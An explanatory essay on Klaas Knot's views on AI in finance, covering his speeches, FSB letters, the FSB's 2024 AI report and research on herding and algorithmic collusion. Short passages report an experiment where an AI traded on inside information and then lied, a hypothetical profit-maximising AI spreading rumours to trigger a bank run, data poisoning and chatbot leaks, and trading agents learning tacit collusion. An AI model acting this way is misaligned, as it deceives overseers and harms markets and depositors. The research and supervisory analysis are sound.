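# Klaas Knot on artificial intelligence and technological change in finance

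## Who is Klaas Knot, and what could he do about AI?

Klaas Knot (born 1967) is a Dutch economist who led the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), from 1 July 2011 to 30 June 2025. From 2 December 2021 to 1 July 2025 he also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a Basel-based body that monitors global finance for the G20 group of large economies. In those years banks and insurers began trying out the kind of AI that powers chatbots, and AI became a regular item in the FSB's reports to the G20. Knot's own record on the subject is small, consisting of one speech devoted to AI, passages in a few others, and a series of letters he signed as Chair.

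Knot came to AI as a financial supervisor. After a doctorate at Groningen on exchange rates and public deficits, he worked at DNB, the International Monetary Fund, the Dutch pensions and insurance supervisor and the Dutch finance ministry. Olaf Sleijpen succeeded him at DNB, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, succeeded him at the FSB.

Darroch (2026), in *Netherlands nominate Klaas Knot to succeed ECB president Lagarde*, reported on 4 November that the Dutch had nominated Knot to lead the European Central Bank (ECB). On 26 November the leaders of the 21 euro area countries chose Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, instead. McHugh and McNeil (2026), in *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head as next European Central Bank*, described the two men mainly by their views on interest rates. Knot was known for favouring higher rates to hold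 down inflation, and an analyst they quoted thought that many indebted governments would want a president who favoured lower ones. As of 7 December the European Council had not formally appointed Hernández de Cos. According to El Español's *La Eurocámara respalda el nombramiento de Hernández de Cos como presidente* (2026), the European Parliament has backed him, the Council will appoint him on 17 December, and he takes office on 8 February 2027.

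### Two offices, two kinds of power

At DNB, Knot had legal powers over a small territory. DNB supervises Dutch insurers, pension funds and smaller banks, and can order a firm to manage a risk better. (The ECB has supervised the largest banks directly since 2014.) These powers apply to financial firms and their activities. DNB (2020) explained in a position paper that it does not supervise the use of technology as such, only the regulated processes and activities in which firms use it. So an insurer that prices its policies with a machine-learning model has to satisfy DNB that it controls the model, but the company that built the model usually doesn't have to satisfy DNB of anything.

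At the FSB, Knot had a global remit but no legal powers. The G20 set up the FSB in April 2009, after the financial crisis, to look after financial stability, which means that payments, lending and markets keep working through shocks. Its 71 member institutions are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 25 jurisdictions, together with international organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the standard-setting bodies, international committees that each write rules for one sector, such as the Basel Committee for banks. Its staff of about 40 and its members look for systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of finance spreads and disrupts the whole system. They also look for vulnerabilities, the FSB's term for weaknesses that let a shock do wider damage.

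No treaty backs any of this. Members promise to carry out agreed standards and undergo peer review, which creates some pressure, but a country can ignore an FSB recommendation without breaking any law.

It therefore usually takes many steps to turn a concern into a binding rule. The G20's ministers and governors ask for a report, or the FSB proposes one. Officials from the member institutions draft it with the secretariat, the members agree on the text by consensus, and the FSB sends it to the G20 and publishes it. The standard-setting bodies may then incorporate the recommendations into their own standards. Finally, national parliaments and regulators, or the European Union, decide what becomes binding.

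Cloud computing is a good example. Knot (2021), in *Big tech and financials*, recalled that the FSB had studied financial firms' use of cloud services two years earlier. It had found no immediate threat to financial stability but had encouraged national authorities to check whether their rules were adequate. By then the EU was preparing the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Knot expected to bring large cloud providers under financial oversight. DORA has applied since January 2025, about five years after the FSB's study. It is hard to tell how much the FSB's encouragement contributed to the law, and Knot did not claim that it had caused it.

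### What a speech or a letter is evidence of

Knot's speeches are the best guide to what he thought worth saying, because he could choose their emphasis. As FSB Chair, he also signed Chair's letters, which are sent to G20 ministers and governors, or to G20 leaders, before they meet. He wrote these for an institution that works by consensus, so a sentence about AI in one of them is good evidence of what a large and varied membership could accept, but much weaker evidence of what Knot would have written alone.

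Even the speeches need to be read with some care, since central bankers share drafts and phrases. In October 2021 Knot told a conference that dialogue is a "two-way street" and that laws also apply to "cool technology". Sleijpen (2021) had used both lines that January in *Keeping our financial system innovative and safe*. In December Knot said that central bankers and supervisors "welcome any technological innovation" with the potential to do certain kinds of good. That line has a precedent in *How can FinTechs help combat financial crime and strengthen trust* (Maijoor, 2021), a speech given in June by a member of DNB's governing board. Lines like these are DNB's house position, which Knot presumably shared. His longer arguments and more unusual examples reflect more of his own thinking.

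AI was also a minor theme for him. One of the first ten entries on the FSB's *Klaas Knot* page, which collects his speeches as Chair, has AI in its title. The others cover topics such as debt, investment funds, crypto-assets and cross-border payments.

### The vocabulary of AI risk in finance

Supervisors discuss AI using a handful of terms, most of which predate it. Third-party dependency is a financial firm's reliance on an outside supplier, such as a cloud or AI model provider. Concentration risk is the danger of many firms depending on the same few suppliers. If a supplier shared by forty banks fails, customers across a country may be unable to pay. Herding means many firms acting alike at once, for instance selling in the same minute because their trading models learned from the same data. The FSB called this "market correlations" in 2024. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model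 that is wrong, misused or too opaque to check. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave a certain output. A lender whose model lacks it cannot tell a rejected applicant or a supervisor the reason for the decision.

### Knot on financial technology, 2016 to 2021

Knot's early remarks on financial technology, or fintech, were positive. Knot (2016) argued in *Innovation in Finance makes Africa work!* that financial innovation would help African countries get ahead, especially if they also strengthened their institutions. DNB was already a little warier, and that same year it listed fintech as a potential risk in its half-yearly review of financial stability.

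Knot discussed the subject most fully in a talk to risk managers in Amsterdam in December 2019. *Risks and benefits of modern financial technology* (Knot, 2019) opened with the history of the Bank of Amsterdam, founded in 1609, when nearly 850 kinds of gold and silver coin were in circulation and people kept debasing them. The bank took in metal and issued deposits of equal value, which merchants trusted. In the late 1770s it secretly began making large loans to the Dutch East India Company. The loans went bad, but the public did not find out for another decade, and the bank collapsed in a run in 1795.

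Knot took this as a warning about stablecoins, private digital money that issuers tie to an asset such as the dollar. Full backing earns trust but leaves the issuer little room to supply credit, which large payment systems need. So the issuer has a reason to start lending, which undermines the backing. More broadly, he concluded that new technology tends to bring old risks, including runs, bubbles and firms that grow too important to fail.

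Knot acknowledged the benefits of fintech. About 1.7 billion adults had no bank account or poor access to finance, and fintech was already reaching some of them, such as rural Chinese households that could put savings into a money market fund by phone. He also cited the risks of cyber-attacks and of outsourcing, which could create new concentration risks as outside suppliers became systemically important.

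He concluded that "at least for now" technology by itself did not seem to pose a material risk to financial stability, because technology companies played only a small part in finance. The world's financial system held assets of 382 trillion dollars, while fintech and large technology companies together had supplied about 0.5% of total credit at the end of 2017.

That works well enough for lenders but badly for suppliers, because a cloud company can bring down a hundred banks without lending any money. Knot seems to have seen this. He said that large technology companies might be a bigger danger than fintech start-ups, because they were entering finance by selling both payment services to the public and cloud services to banks. His only mention of AI in the speech was two words in a list of technologies that were speeding up the adoption of fintech.

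By October 2021, when Knot was the FSB's Vice Chair and about to become its Chair, the supplier problem had become a leading concern. Facebook and WhatsApp had gone down worldwide that week, and he used the outage to illustrate the problem at a conference on regulating big technology companies. There were "only three or four large cloud providers globally", he said, and if any one of them suddenly stopped because of a cyber-attack or insolvency, many financial institutions would be in trouble at the same time. He asked how the system could stay safe once licensed and supervised firms no longer controlled its architecture, and whether big technology companies needed supervision. He left the second question open, but said that regulators had to re-examine their framework and that research from two years earlier might already be out of date, which would include the FSB's own.

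Knot first discussed AI in any detail in December 2021, a week after he became FSB Chair, though he was speaking as President of DNB at a payments conference it ran with the central bank of North Macedonia. In that speech, *On payment trends*, Knot (2021) used a bank's chatbot as his example and set three conditions: AI must not discriminate against groups of consumers, people must always be able to verify its processes, and personal data must be well protected. He added that DNB was working on guidelines with other supervisors.

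These are sensible conditions, and they are all about how firms treat customers. In these speeches Knot discussed AI as a concern for consumers, separately from financial stability, where he worried about cloud providers.

### DNB on AI, 2019 and 2024

In July 2019, DNB published *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by a member of its staff, van der Burgt (2019). Knot was the bank's President at the time, but the words are van der Burgt's and DNB's. The paper groups its principles under soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency (SAFEST).

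Soundness came first for a supervisor concerned with firms' solvency, and it meant that AI applications should be reliable and accurate, behave predictably and follow the rules. Van der Burgt added that this becomes particularly important when financial firms start to use identical or similar AI systems, because systemic risks might then arise. The DNB paper thus raised the worry about herding five years before Knot gave a speech on AI. It also briefly describes the "black box" problem in deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple computing units. A model can become extremely accurate while the people who built it no longer understand how it produces its results.

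Some of the principles required less than their names suggest. Under fairness, a firm had to define its own conception of fairness and then show that its AI conformed to it. Under transparency, it had to explain how and why it used AI, but it had to explain how the applications worked only "where reasonably appropriate". The principles were not binding. DNB called the paper a preliminary view, took comments until 18 October 2019, and asked, among other things, whether regulation was needed. In 2020 DNB was still consulting institutions about the principles. It had also worked with the AFM, the Dutch authority that supervises financial markets and conduct, on a companion study with ten considerations for insurers.

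AFM and DNB returned to the subject in a joint report, *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, published on 9 April 2024 (DNB, 2024). It makes firmer claims than their earlier work. Its central claim is that the legal standards firms must meet are "technology-agnostic", so existing duties to manage risk, run sound operations and take care of customers apply to AI unchanged. Few rules dealt specifically with AI at the time, but the EU's AI regulation was about to add some for checking people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, which it treats as high-risk uses.

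AFM and DNB described a sector that had used AI for some time against fraud and money laundering but was cautious about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They cited a 2022 survey in which 58% of banks worldwide used AI intensively to detect fraud. They also said that too much caution could leave Dutch firms behind foreign competitors. The detailed requirements for the internal models of banks and insurers can make some AI models hard to use, and AFM and DNB thought it might be necessary to change those requirements if such models proved their worth.

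Their list of risks included poor data, discrimination, decisions that nobody can explain, and dependence on a small, mainly non-European group of AI technology suppliers. Knot had made the same argument about dependence on cloud providers in 2021. The remedy was still to supervise the financial firm, and DNB was examining insurers' use of AI that year. The AFM has kept to the same approach since. In April 2026 it held that the current rules on controlled and ethical business operations also cover asset managers' AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026).

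In 2024, AFM and DNB set aside the large subject of how wide-ranging economic changes caused by AI could affect the financial sector. Three months later, Knot gave his speech on AI as FSB Chair, and the subtitle indicated that it would cover the economy as well as the financial system.

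## How did Knot weigh the benefits of AI against its risks?

Knot gave his only speech devoted to AI on 11 July 2024 in Moldova, to a group of countries that share a seat on the boards of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. *The AI adventure* (Knot, 2024) begins with local wine growers, who were using drones to monitor their vines, and moves on to what AI might do for whole economies. It discusses financial risk only in the second half.

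### Productivity, jobs and taxes

Knot hoped that AI would raise productivity. Growth in output per worker had been sluggish in much of the world for years, and he thought generative AI might be the start of a new technological revolution. He referred to studies suggesting that AI could greatly raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) in industries from healthcare to logistics, but he gave no figure for the gain. He also warned that the models of 2024 might look like the Stone Age within five years, so any forecast was a guess.

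Knot expected AI to cause trouble for jobs. Like earlier technologies, it can replace workers or make them more productive, but this time high-skilled and well-paid jobs looked especially vulnerable. According to the IMF figures he cited, almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. The share is about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. In advanced economies, about half of the exposed jobs might suffer and the rest might benefit, or roughly 30% of all jobs each way.

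Knot concluded that poorer countries would see less disruption from AI at first, but that they were also less ready to use it and so could fall further behind. He advised them to prioritize digital infrastructure and skills.

He wanted social safety nets and policies to help people stay employed for workers who lose out. He also wanted governments to look at their taxes, because IMF research had found that several countries' tax systems implicitly favour automation. Suppose a clerk costs an employer €50,000 in pay and €15,000 in payroll taxes, while software that does the same work costs €60,000. The employer saves €5,000 by switching, even though the clerk would be cheaper without the payroll tax.

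### "A slightly more American attitude"

Knot summed up his position by calling AI "neither the great villain nor the great saviour of our time". He said Americans tend to look at the opportunities in an innovation, while Europeans look at the risks and call for regulation. He saw falling behind as a significant risk too, so he called for "a slightly more American attitude" and warned against stifling innovation. AFM and DNB had made a milder version of the same point about Dutch firms three months earlier.

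Knot used his judgement to weigh a large but unmeasured gain against risks that he thought supervisors mostly understood, and he didn't present the result as a calculation. One difficulty is that a bank that adopts AI keeps much of the benefit, but everyone shares the harm if its choice of supplier makes the whole system more fragile. So a relaxed attitude makes more sense for a bank's internal experiments than for services that hundreds of banks rely on.

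### How the four risks work

The FSB was updating a 2017 report on AI at the time, and Knot named the four most important risks that had emerged from the work: concentration, third-party dependency, herding and model risk.

Third-party dependency is the simplest risk. A bank that rents a model to screen loan applications needs the supplier to keep the model running and behaving the same way. If the supplier updates it, the bank may start approving different people before its staff notice. The bank is still responsible for the loans, but it usually can't inspect the model.

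Concentration makes this a problem for the whole system. Two hypothetical groups of ninety banks illustrate the effect. In the first, three model suppliers serve thirty banks each. In the second, every bank has its own supplier. Each supplier in both groups has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others.

| | Three shared suppliers | Ninety separate suppliers |
|---|---|---|
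| Expected number of banks hit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that no bank is hit | 97% | 40% |
| Chance that at least thirty are hit together | about 3% | almost zero |

The 3% is the chance that at least one of the three suppliers fails, or 1 − 0.99³. Each bank faces a 1% risk whether or not it shares a supplier, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find no difference. Sharing also means fewer years with a failure, which could easily be mistaken for safety.

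Large suppliers may be more reliable than small ones, and if they failed a tenth as often, the chance of losing thirty banks at once would drop to 0.3%. But a single cyber-attack might take down all three suppliers, and then their failures would not be independent. Knot thought the market for generative AI was about this concentrated, because its many applications all seemed to rest on "perhaps just three or four" models. He had given the same number for large cloud providers in 2021.

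Herding needs no breakdown. When everyone sells at once, there is nobody left to buy. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out why adding more traders doesn't help. They split each trader's orders into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then the variance of the average remainder across N traders is

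(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the number of traders grows, but ρσ² stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to seven large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and found that ρσ² was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so supervisors who spread banks across more suppliers would protect them against outages but might do little to reduce herding.

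AI traders that act alike do not always harm a market. When Ross and colleagues put LLM traders into a simulated market with accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value than they did with random traders. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only LLMs trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment is better evidence of how much harm shared misinformation can do than of how easily it deceives LLMs. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that model families behave substantially differently from one another, although its markets of LLM traders also settled on the competitive price less well than markets of people.

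Finally, model risk is most dangerous when a model has been doing well. A credit model trained in good years may rate loans accurately until a recession, by which time the bank has stopped checking it. Unless someone can explain why the model rates a loan as safe, the bank can't tell whether that reason will still hold in a downturn. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics calls this "wrong-way risk" in his lecture slides. Danielsson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that trust in AI grows in normal times, but AI has little information about rare and extreme events.

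### Algorithms that learn to collude

Knot acknowledged that AI might connect firms in new ways. He said that autonomous trading agents could interact and create new dynamics, and that some studies had found that algorithms "consistently learn to charge higher prices" through collusion, without communicating directly. He named no study, but his wording is close to the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020).

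Calvano and colleagues had simulated firms set prices over and over in the same market. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged in the last round. With fifteen possible prices and two firms, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the algorithm updates one of them:

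new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next).

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ how much weight it gives the future. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest value. It has no instruction to collude and cannot send messages. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, usually until both strategies had stayed unchanged for 100,000 rounds.

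The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is what firms earn under competition and 100% is what they would earn by acting as a monopoly. Two firms ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices could simply mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one firm to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually rose again, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost money by doing so. This is collusion as economists define it, where high prices last because firms punish anyone who undercuts them. When the researchers set the algorithms to give much less weight to future profits, so that punishment mattered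 less, the profit gain fell to 16%.

These were in effect shops, whereas Knot was talking about trading agents. Calvano and colleagues warned that their analysis could not be applied to financial markets as it stood, although they noted that algorithms there could complete millions of interactions in days or even hours.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) filled part of that gap by simulating traders who know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price against the trader, so a group earns the most if everyone trades gently. The traders came to do this in two ways. When there was little random trading in the market, they learned to respond to a suspicious price move with a burst of aggressive trading, which punished cheating. When there was a lot of random trading,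 aggressive strategies sometimes did badly by chance, and the algorithms dropped them permanently. All the traders ended up trading gently and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

They also linked collusion to concentration. All their traders ran the same algorithm, which made collusion easier, and they suggested that real firms building on similar foundation models could gradually come to coordinate through the shared model.

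The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is partly about vocabulary, but it also raises the substantive question of whether any trader punishes one that stops cooperating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two markets.

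In pricing, Q-learners punished cheating by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheat had. In trading, the rival didn't react and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu then trained small LLMs to set prices. Those that practised against copies of themselves learned fixed habits and didn't respond to their rivals. Those that practised against a cheat learned to match its price cuts, but this was enough to deter a 10% cut in only four of nine training runs. LLMs that were prompted but not trained this way rarely punished cheating.

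So the research supports Knot's remark about prices better than it supports the worry about trading that led him to it. A regulator can break up a cartel by making it harder for members to punish those who defect, but that won't help if the traders are merely cautious.

### Are the risks really familiar?

Knot's central claim in the speech was that AI's risks are familiar ones "wearing new disguises". He needed this claim to reconcile his relaxed view of innovation with his role as chair of a body that monitors financial risks. He argued that supervisors already had frameworks for assessing concentration, third-party dependency and interconnectedness, but that this was no reason for complacency.

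Speed and herding are clearly older than generative AI. This history gives Knot's view a good deal of support, and some of the evidence comes from people more worried than he was. Danielsson points out that the transatlantic telegraph cut the information lag between the London and New York markets from about ten days to nothing in 1866. Computer-driven selling contributed to the crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 funds running the same strategies unwound them together. Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that high-frequency traders amplified the "flash crash" of May 2010 but did not trigger it.

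Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, agreed with Knot about how AI could cause herding, but not about the rules. In a July 2023 speech, he warned that AI could promote herding because firms would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator", according to MFDF's *Gensler Delivers Remarks on AI at National Press Club Event* (2023). This is very close to Knot's point about three or four models. Gensler concluded that AI would require new thinking on macroprudential policy, meaning rules that protect the system as a whole, and Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that current regulations were not sufficient. FedScoop reported that at a later event he also called AI a "net positive" for the efficiency of financial markets.

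The harder challenge is about speed. In VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours. They reasoned that when a shock hits, every bank must choose whether to run or stay. A bank does better to hold on and perhaps buy cheaply if the shock is mild, but to sell before everyone else does if it is severe. AI systems make that choice faster than people, and each can infer the others' moves from market prices. If they all treat the shock as mild, they calm the market, but if they all run, the crisis may be well advanced before the authorities have met. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore think AI could stabilise the system, but they expect the crises that do happen to be more intense.

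Danielsson has other worries that are less easily classed as familiar risks. Supervisors who adopt the same few models as the banks will have the same blind spots, and when everyone's reports agree, they may take that as evidence that the reports are right. He also worries that fines and prison can't restrain software the way they restrain people. He cites an experiment in which researchers told an AI to obey securities law and maximise profits, and it traded on inside information and then lied about it.

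Knot could fairly reply that recognising a risk tells supervisors where to look, even if the details are new. Danielsson himself argues that a list of AI dangers is not an analysis, because they map onto a small set of fundamental vulnerabilities. Markets have also adapted to speed before. Aldridge describes how the American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to curb the race between fast traders. AI is also in one way easier to police than people. Calvano and colleagues note that an authority can demand a pricing algorithm and test it in a replica of the market, which it could never do with a human manager. Writing new rules early has its own dangers. Given the confusion over whether trading algorithms collude at all, for example, a regulator could target the wrong problem.

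This reply is strong on concentration and model risk, where supervisors have years of practice. It is weaker on speed, because a central bank that needs an afternoon to arrange emergency lending can understand a run and still act too late. It is also weaker on suppliers, because supervisors' familiar powers mostly cover only financial firms. Knot said that the FSB's work on AI was "purely analytical" at that stage and that it was not developing policy options, so his confidence in the existing tools rested on experience with older risks.

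### Madrid, June 2025

Knot returned to AI briefly in his last address as FSB Chair, at the Bank of Spain in Madrid on 12 June 2025. *How is the water?* (Knot, 2025) is mostly about investment funds and other non-banks, bank rules and climate change. He mentioned AI by name once, as an area where "we have only started to see its full impact". The risks he then listed were those of technology in general, including crypto-assets, so the passage is weak evidence of how he judged AI.

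Still, his emphasis had changed. He now saw the danger in "the speed and scale of adoption" and gave the example of cyber-attacks, which he had not mentioned in Moldova. He also said that technology can speed up a crisis, as Danielsson and Uthemann had been arguing. He still listed the concentration of services in "a few key providers", a risk he had raised in some form since 2019. He no longer mentioned herding, model risk or explainability, and he no longer offered the reassurance that supervisors had seen it all before.

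He did not repeat the call for a more American attitude either. In the speech, he warned politicians not to confuse simplifying bank rules with deregulation, which would leave banks with thinner buffers against losses. The two positions are compatible, since a supervisor can want banks to be free to try new tools and to hold enough capital in case the tools fail.

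## How did Knot's letters put AI on the G20's financial agenda?

Knot used his letters to keep AI on the G20's agenda, first promising reports about it and then delivering them. He wrote little about AI in the letters themselves. Even on 15 November 2024, when the Financial Stability Board (2024) had a full report on AI for the G20's leaders, Knot devoted only about 130 of his letter's roughly 1,000 words to AI.

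Knot usually had more urgent things than AI to write about. In July 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Ahead of G20 meeting, FSB chair warns of economic slowdown* (2022), he warned of slower growth, rising inflation and growing debts. He also warned of hidden borrowing among non-banks (investment funds and other firms that do some of what banks do).

The AI report goes back to a letter of 20 February 2024, in which Knot and the Financial Stability Board (2024) set out their plans for the year. He wrote that the FSB, "responding to the G20's call", was due to report on tokenisation (issuing or representing assets as digital tokens on a shared ledger) in October and on AI in November. The letter mentioned AI in three sentences, each of which also covered other technologies, and in one line of the annex.

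Knot attributed the request for the AI report to the G20 as a whole and did not say who had made it. By contrast, he named Brazil, which held the G20 presidency that year, as wanting work on nature-related risks. The idea for the AI report could still have started at the FSB, since many of the central bankers who receive the FSB Chair's letters also belong to the FSB.

The Financial Stability Board (2024) published Knot's next letter on 22 July, eleven days after he gave a speech in Moldova entirely about AI. The letter covered debt, property prices, non-banks, stablecoins and biodiversity loss, but not AI (Financial Stability Board, 2024). The omission probably reflects timing more than Knot's opinion, because he used most of the letter to introduce the two reports due that month, and neither was about AI.

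### Deposits that no longer stick

Knot's letter of 18 October 2024 (Financial Stability Board, 2024) is mostly about technology, but AI appears in only one sentence. Knot wrote that bank deposits could become even less "sticky" if the use of AI, tokenisation and digital wallets increased further.

A deposit is sticky if the customer tends to leave it where it is. Banks depend on sticky deposits because they lend most of the money out for years while promising to repay depositors on demand. Suppose a bank has €10 billion in deposits and can raise €2 billion in cash at short notice. If worried customers withdraw €400 million a day, the cash lasts five days, which gives the central bank time to check the bank's collateral and lend against it. If they withdraw €2.5 billion on the first day, the bank runs out of cash before evening, even though its loans are just as good as in the first case.

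The runs of March 2023 were closer to the second case. Silicon Valley Bank in California announced losses on its bonds on a Wednesday, customers withdrew about a quarter of its deposits the next day, and regulators closed it the day after. The FSB concluded that technology had made deposits easier and faster to move, which can speed up a run. It was more cautious about social media, finding "some evidence" that posts, including false rumours, could start or accelerate a run.

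Knot made a forecast about AI in his letter but did not explain the mechanism. The FSB explained it a month later in its AI report. Companies increasingly have access to software that partly automates cash management and can react in real time to news about a bank or to a better interest rate elsewhere. Payment systems are also moving towards operating around the clock. A finance director who hears a rumour about a bank on Friday evening may wait until Monday to act, whereas software can move the money within seconds. If a thousand companies use similar software, they may all move their money at once.

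Knot concluded that bank managers and authorities had to be able to react more quickly. Banks needed to be able to borrow from the central bank at short notice, and authorities needed plans for a bank that fails fast.

The same letter gives his best real example of third-party dependency, although he did not connect it with AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed computers around the world, and many financial firms could not carry out their core business for a time. The quick repair kept the outage from threatening financial stability, but Knot cited the outage as a reason to manage concentration among suppliers and to test for several failures at once.

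Tokenisation worried him less. The FSB thought tokenisation was still used too little to endanger the financial system. That could change if its use grew a lot, if firms used it to build complex products that trade automatically, and if supervisors failed to keep up.

### The AI report of November 2024

The FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* on 14 November 2024, the day before Knot's letter to the leaders. The paper updated a November 2017 report, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*.

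The FSB had already described many of the uses in 2017, including credit scoring, trading, compliance and customer service. It also warned that a shock could affect firms with the same models and data as if they were a single institution. The FSB was discussing this kind of herding two years before van der Burgt raised it at DNB.

Firms' reasons for wanting AI had not changed much since 2017 either. They still hoped to make money, keep up with competitors and comply with regulations more cheaply. The supply of AI had changed, though, and a bank could now rent a ready-made model and instruct it in ordinary language, where it would once have needed specialists to build one. This made AI much more accessible but also made banks more dependent on whoever trained the model. After seven years, the FSB still had no clear evidence on another question from 2017, whether AI would lead to a financial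 sector dominated by fewer firms.

The FSB acknowledged that its evidence on how many firms used AI was limited. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the share of respondents using machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. But answering was voluntary, and 58% of the firms approached in 2022 did not reply. The true share among all the firms approached that year could have been anywhere from 30%, if none of those that did not reply used machine learning, to 88%, if all of them did. An American survey from June 2024 found that only 4.7% of firms across the economy used any of five AI technologies to produce goods or services. The figure for finance was higher but below 6.7%. The FSB suggested that some firms might be talking up their use of AI because they felt pressure to be seen adopting it.

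The supervisors' own data were mostly irregular snapshots of narrow groups of firms, and they knew even less about firms outside financial regulation. They often could not tell whether AI was central to how a bank measured its risks or just a convenience. The difference matters for financial stability because a crisis could start if every bank in a country used the same model to decide when to sell, whereas an outage in a chatbot they all used to summarise documents would only be a nuisance.

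The FSB named four main groups of vulnerabilities: dependence on a concentrated group of suppliers, market correlations (herding), cyber risk, and model risk together with poor data and governance. In Moldova, Knot had also listed four risks, but not cyber risk. The FSB added it and kept the total at four by merging third-party dependency with concentration.

The FSB warned that generative AI could help less skilled criminals write malicious software and impersonate people. It cited research in which large language models had hacked websites on their own. Attackers can also tamper with the data an AI model learns from or trick a chatbot into revealing confidential information. The FSB expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term, because banks were adopting the technology cautiously and criminals had no reason to be cautious. Cyber experts at central banks were more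 hopeful. In one survey, most of them thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks for cybersecurity.

Knot had worried in Moldova that generative AI rested on perhaps three or four models. The FSB agreed that concentration among model providers was a growing concern, but in an annex it compared three layers of the AI supply chain and judged model training to be the most competitive. About two thirds of the new foundation models released in 2023 were open source, up from one third in 2021. Concentration was highest in the design and manufacture of AI chips.

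A bank that owns its chips and has downloaded a model can keep running it for years if chip deliveries stop, but a bank that rents its model through the cloud loses it when the cloud goes down. The FSB expected many financial firms to get their models through the cloud. In a sudden breakdown, the cloud providers Knot had worried about in 2021 may therefore matter more than the chipmakers.

The FSB also discussed fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not work as intended or within the law. An AI told to maximise profit might spread rumours about a bank to cause a run while betting against its shares. In the same passage, the FSB cited the collusion studies by Calvano and colleagues and by Dou and colleagues, which are probably the ones Knot had in mind in Moldova.

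Finally, the FSB made three requests, saying that authorities and standard-setting bodies "may wish to" fill the gaps in their data, assess whether existing rules are adequate, and improve their own ability to supervise AI, for instance by sharing information across borders. It suggested surveys, reporting by regulated firms and more contact with AI developers. The tokenisation report, published a month earlier, had ended with much the same requests in the same order, so they may reflect the FSB's usual practice as much as anything particular about AI.

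### The follow-up in 2025

Knot took up the first request in his letters. In his February 2025 letter, the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2025), he promised a report on how authorities could monitor the adoption of AI and assess the vulnerabilities it creates. In his last letter, dated 21 April 2025, Knot and the Financial Stability Board (2025) confirmed that the report would come in October and called the work on "AI monitoring" a key part of staying vigilant. The Financial Stability Board (2025) published the report that October, after Andrew Bailey had become Chair.

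The FSB made less progress on the second request. In November Knot had told the G20's leaders that the FSB would assess whether existing frameworks were sufficient, but he announced no such assessment in either of his 2025 letters. There are good reasons to collect data first, but without the assessment, the central claim behind the FSB's restraint was still untested when he left.

AI was still a side issue. The Financial Stability Board's (2025) press release on the April letter highlighted non-banks, cyber incidents and cross-border payments, but did not mention AI.

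### Why crypto got a rulebook and AI got reports

Under Knot, the FSB had treated crypto-assets differently from AI. In July 2023 it issued a global regulatory framework with recommendations for crypto-asset activities and stablecoins, and the G20's leaders endorsed it in New Delhi that September. Like the FSB's other work, the framework was not binding, but it set out what governments' rules should achieve, which the AI report did not.

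Knot made the case for the framework nine days after his February 2024 letter, in a keynote to ASIFMA, an association of financial firms in Asia. In *At a cross-roads*, Knot (2024) explained that countries had been writing crypto rules that were not always consistent, and that a company could escape strict rules by serving customers from abroad. Some crypto firms combined functions that traditional finance usually keeps apart, and most of these firms lacked proper governance. He mentioned the collapse of the exchange FTX. He added that regulating crypto did not mean approving of it, and reminded investors that they might lose their money.

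Knot's guiding principle was "same activity, same risk, same regulation", which largely explains why he wanted new rules for crypto but not for AI. A stablecoin issuer takes people's money and promises to repay it, much as a bank does, but often without a bank's supervision, so under this principle it needs new rules. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans is already subject to the rules for lending. In his November letter, Knot wrote that existing frameworks addressed "many" of AI's vulnerabilities. The FSB pointed to requirements that firms manage their cyber, operational, model and third-party risks.

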